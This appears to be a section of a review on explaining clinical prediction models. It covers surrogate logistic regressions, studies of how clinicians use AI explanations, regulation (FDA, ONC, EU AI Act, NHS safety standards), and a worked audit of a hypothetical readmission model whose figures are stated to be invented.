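In *Explainable AI for Equitable Nurse Scheduling*, 82 of 156 nurses regularly viewed SHAP explanations of their work schedules, and nurses who used them more tended to be more satisfied. The study did not test whether the nurses interpreted the rankings correctly, so their frequent use does not show that they understood them.

The most direct test of understanding comes from banking. In *Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable?* (2024), Dervovic, Lécué and colleagues invited 101 AI researchers and practitioners at JPMorgan to take a survey and analysed the answers of 36. Each question showed a logistic regression's intercept and two coefficients, the values of the two inputs, and the predicted probability. One input then changed, and participants had to say whether the probability would rise or fall, and whether by about 0.05, 0.1,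 0.2 or 0.3. They could answer "don't know" about the size.

They answered the same questions about a linearised version of each model, which replaces the curve between log-odds and probability with a straight line. If z is the log-odds, the linearised model predicts

$$p = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{z}{5.2}$$

and cuts the result off at 0 and 1. Dividing a coefficient by 5.2 therefore gives the change in probability for a one-unit change in the input, as long as the result stays between those limits.

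Participants were only slightly better at judging the direction of a change with the linearised models than with the logistic ones. The 95% interval for the difference in success rates was 3 to 16 percentage points for direction and 23 to 50 points for size. When judging size with the logistic models, participants most often answered "don't know", and wrong answers were the next most common. Even so, most participants said neither kind of model was easier to use. Thirteen preferred the linearised models and one preferred the logistic ones.

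These results apply directly to the coefficients of a surrogate logistic regression, since the arithmetic is the same. They suggest that readers can use the signs but can't easily turn the numbers into changes in risk. The survey did not specify the type of model, so someone who knew the formula and had a calculator might do better. Clinicians might do worse, because the participants worked with AI professionally and a clinical surrogate would have many more than two inputs.

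Linearising a clinical surrogate would cause new problems. The straight line reaches zero where the logistic curve gives a risk of about 7%, so every patient below that risk would have a predicted risk of 0%. In many hospital mortality models, most patients would fall below it. At a risk of 10%, the line also overstates the effect of a small change by a factor of about two.

Berman, Gregoromichelaki and Parai, in *From Interpretability to Clinically Relevant Linguistic Explanations* (2025), keep the original models and describe the coefficients in words. Their tool explains predictions about spinal surgery with sentences such as "The less back pain, the higher the calculated probability of a successful outcome", and gives the maximum difference in probability as 13 percentage points. They calculate this limit from the steepest part of the curve, so the difference for a particular patient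 may be much smaller.

Four of five invited surgeons, including a co-author, tested a prototype. The surgeons asked for the inputs to be sorted by size of effect. When one had to explain a prediction to an imagined patient, the surgeon correctly said that age made success "statistically" less likely. One participant asked whether the real effect of age was "a curve rather than linear", which was a good question because the model assumed a linear effect. The question would be harder to answer with a surrogate, because the surrogate might use a straight line where the black box used a curve.

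### Explanations and a biased model

In a randomised study published in JAMA in 2023, Jabbour and colleagues tested whether explanations help clinicians notice a bad model. According to The Hospitalist, they assigned 226 clinicians to see AI predictions with explanations and 231 to see predictions alone. The participants were hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They assessed nine written cases of acute respiratory failure, deciding whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

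Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) reports that clinicians' accuracy rose 4.4 percentage points over the baseline when they saw a standard model's predictions with explanations. Accuracy fell 11.3 points when they saw predictions from a deliberately biased model, and explanations did not prevent the drop.

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes explanations that gave evidence of bias by highlighting irrelevant signs, such as low bone density in patients over 80. They marked areas of an image, so the clinicians had to work out what the model was using and why that was wrong. A ranking that listed "bone density" by name might be easier to question, but this study can't show whether it is.

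The MHRA group's paper also includes a pilot study with eight clinicians who had not attended the workshops. They first assessed ten synthetic patients on their own. For each patient, they then saw the neural network's prediction, its confidence and explanations, including LIME, which fits a local surrogate. The majority disagreed with the network about six patients and switched to its answer for five. Switching appears to have corrected their assessment of four low-risk patients, but it led them to miss a high-risk patient they had initially identified.

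All eight said the explanations increased their confidence. No group saw the network's predictions without explanations, so the pilot can't show how much the predictions or the explanations each contributed to the changes.

### Advice alone and advice with an explanation

Three studies separate the effect of an AI's advice from the effect of its explanation. In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (2026), He, Ying and colleagues asked clinicians to choose insulin doses and compared those doses with an expert panel's. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (2025), Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues asked nine sonographers and a doctor to estimate the age of a pregnancy from ultrasound images. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* includes the third study,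 in which neurosurgeons read brain scans.

| Readers and measure | Explanation | No AI | Advice alone | Advice and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 clinicians, error in insulin dose (units) | scored inputs for one patient, from a local regression | 1.14 | 1.01 | 0.89 |
| 10 clinicians, error in age of pregnancy (days) | comparisons with parts of training images | 23.5 | 15.7 | 14.3 |
| 35 neurosurgeons, accuracy | heat maps | 82.5% | 87.7% | 88.5% |

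Results improved slightly in all three studies when readers also saw an explanation, but none of the improvements was statistically significant. The studies were small, so they don't rule out a modest benefit. All three also presented the three conditions in the same order, so practice could account for some of the improvement.

The insulin study is the most relevant to surrogates. Its software alters a patient's inputs, records how the network's recommended dose changes, and fits a penalised regression to the results. Clinicians could then see the ten inputs or pairs of inputs that most influenced the dose. This ranking is local to one patient, so the study doesn't test whether clinicians can use a ranking for a whole population.

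He and colleagues found that AI clearly improved accuracy only among clinicians with one to three years of experience. The accuracy of more experienced clinicians changed little. But confidence rose in both groups, and the overall average went from 7.18 out of 10 without AI to 7.79 with advice and 8.49 with explanations.

He and colleagues also tested whether the content of the explanations mattered. In ten cases, they kept the advice the same but shuffled the contributions among the inputs without telling the clinicians. The benefit, a combined score for accuracy and confidence, shrank and in some cases became negative, especially for the less experienced group. The clinicians were therefore responding to what the explanations contained, and a wrong explanation could do harm.

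Averages can hide large differences between readers. In the pregnancy study, some participants did worse with explanations than with advice alone. Those who said the explanations had helped tended to improve, but neither age nor experience predicted who would. But in an earlier prescribing study that Nicolson and colleagues cite, doctors' opinions of the explanations did not match how much the explanations influenced them. A hospital therefore can't rely on a satisfaction survey to tell whether explanations improve decisions.

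The format of an explanation may affect doctors' trust more than their accuracy. In *Optimal presentation of decision explanations*, Chu, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 22 general practitioners AI advice on lung disease, explained by decision trees, flowcharts, tables or highlighted text. Trust was highest with highlighted text, but accuracy did not differ significantly between formats. The doctors were right in more than 95% of cases even when the AI was less reliable, so no format could have improved accuracy much. Every doctor saw explanations, so the study had no comparison with advice alone.

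A trial could avoid order effects by assigning each physician to only one condition. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* did this by randomly assigning 101 physicians to no advice, plain advice, advice with alternative diagnoses, or advice with step-by-step reasoning. Adding a group that sees a feature ranking would let researchers directly compare rankings with clinical explanations.

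### Do plausible explanations invite unearned trust?

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* that explanations of single predictions can't give doctors the assurance they seek. An explanation may show which inputs affected a prediction, but the doctor still has to decide whether the model used them sensibly. People tend to assume that it did if they would have used the same inputs. The explanation may also be wrong about the model, and a doctor usually can't check this for a given patient. A plausible explanation can therefore increase trust in good and bad predictions alike. Ghassemi and colleagues instead recommend testing models thoroughly, on patients from the developers' own hospital and from elsewhere.

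In the insulin study, He and colleagues asked three experts to review the explanations, then added constraints to the regression so that its results would agree with medical knowledge. In one case, the original explanation gave a negative effect to the combination of a recently reduced insulin dose and rising blood glucose. The researchers judged this medically wrong, and the constraint made the effect positive. But the constraint changed only the explanation, so if the network did lower the dose in response to that combination, the new explanation would hide a dangerous error.

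Across 40 cases, the share of explanation items that experts considered fully correct rose from 52.5% to 74.3%. This share measures agreement with medical knowledge, not fidelity to the network. An analyst who adjusts a surrogate until its coefficients look sensible would likewise improve that agreement without necessarily improving fidelity.

In the MHRA pilot, regulators treated agreement between the clinicians' main risk factors and the network's as a sign that the network had identified the right ones. But agreement on which inputs matter would not reveal whether the network had reversed the direction of a risk factor's effect. Berman and colleagues make the related point that readers given a bare list, such as glucose, body mass index and age, may supply their own reasons for why each input matters and feel that they understand a model that works differently.

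Explanations do not always increase trust. In the pregnancy study, average agreement with "I trust the algorithm" went from 3.3 to 3.0 out of 5 after participants saw explanations, a change that could be due to chance. A systematic review by Rosenbacke and colleagues, summarised in *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, found that clear and relevant explanations could increase clinicians' trust, while confusing ones could leave it unchanged or reduce it. However, a clear and relevant explanation is not necessarily faithful to the model.

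Evidence that explanations help people reject bad advice would be a better challenge to Ghassemi and colleagues. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* describes a study in which clinicians with explanations were better overall at accepting correct recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones. The review also found over-reliance in some studies, particularly when explanations were very reassuring or clinicians were short of time. A study can detect over-reliance only if some of its advice is wrong. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* used only cases where the advice was correct, so following it could not have misled participants.

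Defenders of explanations also point out that testing can't cover every situation a model will meet. *Why we do need Explainable AI for Healthcare* makes a broader case for keeping explanations as a means of control alongside clinical validation. That case is stronger for global rankings than for explanations at the bedside. Ghassemi and colleagues themselves see a role for explanations in finding faults and auditing systems, where the reader has time to run further tests. A ranking with age at the top is weak evidence that a model is sound, because many flawed models would also rank age first. An unexpected input or coefficient sign is more useful, because the auditor can change that input, rerun the model and see how the output changes.

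## Regulatory documents and a procedure for reading a ranking

A hospital can't count on regulation to provide a feature ranking for a clinical model, or evidence that a ranking is faithful. The main American, British and European texts cover a model's purpose, data and performance, but none requires a ranking or a fidelity figure.

### FDA guidance on decision support

US law exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance issued on 29 January, interprets the four criteria for this exemption. The software must not analyse images or signals such as an ECG, must work from ordinary medical information, and must support a health professional's decision without replacing it. The fourth criterion is that professionals must be able to review the basis for a recommendation themselves, so that they don't rely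 primarily on the software.

To meet this criterion, the FDA recommends that developers explain in plain language who the software is for, which inputs it needs and why they are relevant, and how they built and validated the algorithm. It also recommends that the output identify missing or unexpected values for the patient. These recommendations are not binding and do not include a ranking or a fidelity figure.

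A developer could use a surrogate's ranking to help explain why the inputs are relevant, but this would be a weak way to meet the criterion. The FDA says professionals benefit from seeing how the software's logic applied to the particular patient, whereas a global ranking is the same for every patient. If the surrogate matches the black box badly for some patients, their doctors would be reviewing the basis for the surrogate's predictions rather than the black box's.

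Time-critical software can't meet the fourth criterion, because its users have too little time for review. For example, the FDA intends to regulate software that predicts death in hospital from near real-time measurements to guide immediate care. The agency does not intend to enforce device rules for software that estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant, if it meets the other conditions. A 30-day readmission score based on ordinary records would probably be closer to the transplant software.

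### Certification of health-record software

A separate federal programme certifies electronic health record software. Since January 2025, certified software that offers a predictive tool, such as a readmission score, has had to give users 31 "source attributes", according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). These include the tool's funding, known risks, performance and maintenance plans. Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) also lists the nature of the training data and inputs. A developer could supply all of this without ranking the inputs or measuring an explanation's fidelity.

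Even these requirements are about to end, because in October 2026 the US government finalised a rule that removes them, along with developers' duty to manage the risks of such tools. *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements* (Landi, 2026) reports that the final rule is much narrower than the December 2025 proposal. But it still removes the attributes, according to *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026).

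ONC published the rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), on 28 October. Most of it takes effect on 27 December 2026, and the rest on 1 January 2027. After that, a hospital that wants this information may have to negotiate for it in its vendor contract.

### Transparency principles and TRIPOD+AI

In June 2024, the FDA, Health Canada and the UK's MHRA published joint transparency principles for medical devices that use machine learning. They describe transparency as clear communication of a device's intended use, development, performance and, where available, its logic (how it reached a result). The principles are voluntary and don't require a ranking or a fidelity figure.

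TRIPOD+AI, also from 2024, is a 27-item checklist for research papers that develop or test clinical prediction models. Authors who follow it report how they handled each predictor and how well the model performed, with confidence intervals, including in key subgroups. They also give enough detail, such as a formula or code, for others to obtain predictions for new patients, or state any restrictions on access.

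The checklist doesn't require a ranking or a fidelity figure either, so a study could follow it fully and still publish a surrogate without reporting its fidelity. Caterson and colleagues found that five of six studies didn't report it. Other researchers could still measure the fidelity themselves if they had access to the model's predictions.

### The EU AI Act

Article 13 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret their output. The instructions must include, where applicable, information that helps to explain the output and, when appropriate, the system's performance for specific groups of people. A feature ranking can help explain the output, but the article does not require one and sets no standard for fidelity.

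Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions that organisations base on a high-risk system. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The explanation does not have to include a ranking or a fidelity figure, and a global ranking would not be enough because the right concerns a single decision.

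The right covers only systems listed in the Act's Annex III, as Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86* explains. Annex III includes systems for triaging emergency patients and for deciding who is eligible for public healthcare services. A readmission score that is high-risk only because it is a medical device therefore seems to fall outside Article 86.

The application dates changed in July 2026. The amending regulation, available in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postpones Article 13 to 2 December 2027 for systems listed in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for medical devices. Article 86 keeps the general start date of 2 August 2026, given in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. However, the regulation also postpones the rules that classify systems as high-risk, so it is unclear how far patients can use Article 86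 before December 2027.

High-risk systems on the market before the new dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities, which may include some public hospitals, must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

Article 13 may never fully apply to medical devices. The amendment allows the European Commission to limit it where other product law gives at least equivalent protection, and the Commission must specify these limits by 2 August 2027. A separate proposal, described in the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine*, would exempt medical devices from all of the Act's high-risk requirements. The European Parliament aims to vote on its position in early 2027, according to the Council of the European Union.

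### A proposal to put explanations in NHS hazard logs

Two NHS safety standards, DCB0129 for manufacturers and DCB0160 for organisations that deploy their software, require a hazard log, which records what could harm patients, how to control each risk, and the supporting evidence. *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety* (Gigiu, 2025) proposes a framework for adding explanations of AI models to this evidence. Gigiu is a nurse and independent researcher, so the framework is not NHS policy, and nobody has yet tested it in a live NHS setting.

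Global feature rankings enter the hazard log at the first of the framework's five checkpoints. In a simulated example, SHAP values show that a sepsis model relies heavily on age and white blood cell count but little on lactate and respiratory rate. The safety team records the risk that the model will miss unusual cases. After the developers retrain the model with additional data, importance is spread more evenly across the features, and the team adds this result to its safety evidence.

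Recording the hazard is sensible, because an odd ranking can prompt a useful test. The more even ranking after retraining is weaker evidence. Lactate might have ranked low because the model ignored it, because few patients had abnormal values, or because a correlated input carried the same information. The team would have to test the retrained model on unusual cases to find out whether it still misses them. Gigiu likewise calls explanations "corroborative rather than conclusive" and recommends using them alongside tests of performance and bias.

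The framework recommends reporting how stable explanations are and storing each one with the model version it describes, but it does not require a fidelity figure. A hazard log that cites a surrogate would need one, because the recorded hazard might otherwise exist only in the surrogate.

Gigiu also recommends tracking feature importance after deployment to detect changes in the model. Standardised coefficients can mislead because they also depend on the mix of patients. To detect a change in the model itself, an analyst can run the old and new versions on the same stored patient records and fit a surrogate to each.

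### Seven questions to ask about a ranking

A reader can check a published ranking by asking the following questions in order. A bad answer to any of the first four can make the rest unnecessary.

1. Did the analyst fit the regression to the black box's outputs or to patients' outcomes? If to outcomes, the ranking describes the patients and not the black box.
2. Which patients did the analyst use? The ranking may not hold for a different population, and simulated patients may include impossible ones.
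3. Which of the black box's inputs did the regression lack? Those inputs can't appear in the ranking, and other inputs may get the credit for their effects.
4. How closely does the surrogate match the black box on held-out patients, overall, within groups and near the decision threshold? An AUC against outcomes does not answer this question.
5. How did the analyst handle units and correlated inputs? Standardised coefficients and a shared score for closely related measurements are good signs.
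6. How stable are the ranks? If the intervals of two inputs overlap widely, the reader should not rely on their order.
7. Does the black box itself respond when someone changes a top-ranked input? This needs access to the black box, but it can correct errors that the surrogate introduced.

### An example with a readmission model

Suppose a hospital uses a commercial neural network to predict readmission within 30 days of discharge, and a nurse phones every patient with a predicted risk of at least 20%. The network's inputs are 30 columns of data and the text of the discharge letter. An auditor fits a surrogate logistic regression with 15 inputs, and the top five are below. All the figures are invented.

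| Input | Standardised coefficient | 95% interval of rank | Coefficient in outcome regression | Network's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admissions in the past year | 0.56 | 1 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| Number of medicines | 0.28 | 2–4 | 0.26 | 0.02 |
| Poor kidney function (creatinine and urea) | 0.26 | 2–4 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| Length of stay | 0.24 | 2–4 | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| Dialysis | 0.20 | 5–7 | 0.21 | not tested |

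The last column shows how much the network's log-odds rise, on average, when the auditor raises an input by one standard deviation and reruns the network. The auditor did not test dialysis this way, because adding it to patients with healthy kidneys would create impossible cases.

The first three questions have clear answers. The auditor fitted the regression to the network's predicted probabilities for 8,000 of the hospital's own recent discharges. The regression had no information from the discharge letters, which is a serious gap.

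On 4,000 later discharges, the surrogate has an R² of 0.85 on log-odds. Its typical error changes a patient's odds by a factor of 1.4, which would turn a 20% risk into 15% or 26%. The surrogate and the network lead to the same decision about whether to phone for 89% of patients, but for only 69% of those whose network-predicted risk is between 15% and 25%.

For the 200 patients on dialysis, R² is 0.55, with a 95% interval from about 0.46 to 0.64. R² can be low within a group just because its members have similar predicted risks, so the auditor also checks the size of the errors. The typical error for dialysis patients is a factor of 1.7 in the odds, enough to turn a 20% risk into 13% or 30%, so the surrogate does match the network less well for them. Leaving them out would raise the overall R² only from 0.85 to 0.86, because they are just one in 20 of all patients.

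The auditor handled units and correlated inputs well by standardising the coefficients and giving creatinine and urea a joint score. Admissions clearly rank first, but the order of the next three inputs is uncertain.

Much of the poor fit for dialysis patients arises because the surrogate adds 0.40 to every patient's log-odds for one extra admission in the past year. When the auditor reruns the network with one extra admission, its log-odds rise by 0.42 for most patients but by only 0.15 for those on dialysis, perhaps because many of their admissions are planned. Adding an interaction between dialysis and admissions to the surrogate raises R² from 0.55 to 0.80 for dialysis patients, but only from 0.85 to 0.86 overall.

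The number of medicines has very little effect on the network's output. The auditor adds four medicines to each patient's record and to the letter, because the letter would otherwise still contain the old list. The network's log-odds rise by 0.02, whereas the surrogate predicts a rise of 0.28. In the surrogate, the number of medicines is probably a proxy for illnesses that the letters describe.

The network responds to length of stay about as strongly as the surrogate suggests, but the feature's coefficient in the outcome regression is only a third as large. If a bootstrap interval for this difference excludes zero, the network probably gives length of stay more weight than readmissions at this hospital justify. This could happen if the vendor trained the network on patients elsewhere.

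### What each reader may conclude

Gigiu suggests giving clinicians simple explanations, safety officers detailed audit trails, and developers technical diagnostics. These readers can also draw different conclusions from the readmission ranking.

A bedside clinician may conclude that the network's predicted risk depends strongly on recent admissions, and less strongly on kidney function and length of stay. This helps in spotting bad inputs. If the record omits two recent admissions to another hospital, for example, the predicted risk is probably too low. But the clinician can't use the ranking to explain why a particular patient scored 24%, and should be especially cautious about applying it to someone on dialysis.

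A hospital auditor may conclude that the network treats previous admissions differently for dialysis patients, and that the original surrogate should not be used to describe the network's predictions for them. The auditor should also remove the number of medicines from any list of features the network relies on. The dialysis finding and the possible overweighting of length of stay both belong in the hazard log as matters to investigate.

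The network may be right to give planned admissions less weight, so the auditor can't yet say that its predictions for dialysis patients are wrong. To check, the auditor would have to compare predicted with actual readmissions, and 200 patients may be too few. If the network predicts 50 readmissions among them, chance alone could easily produce anything from 38 to 62.

The developer may use the findings to decide what to test or change, such as separating planned from emergency admissions or retraining the network on this hospital's patients. The developer should also check whether the hospital needs the network. *Integrating Explainable AI in Medical Devices* recommends choosing an interpretable model if it performs about as well as a black box. In that paper's test on heart-attack risk, logistic regression had an AUC of 0.90 and the neural network 0.80, although a random forest reached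 0.96. The auditor's outcome regression is a starting point for the same comparison with the readmission model.

The coefficients describe the network's predictions, not the effects of treatment, so none of these readers may conclude that shorter stays or better kidney function would prevent readmissions. The ranking also doesn't show that the network is accurate, fair or safe. Factors missing from the ranking may still affect the predictions. For example, a discharge letter might mention that a patient is homeless or needs an interpreter, and either fact could change the network's prediction without appearing in the ranking. If the vendor updates the network, the auditor has to repeat the analysis before anyone relies on the ranking again.
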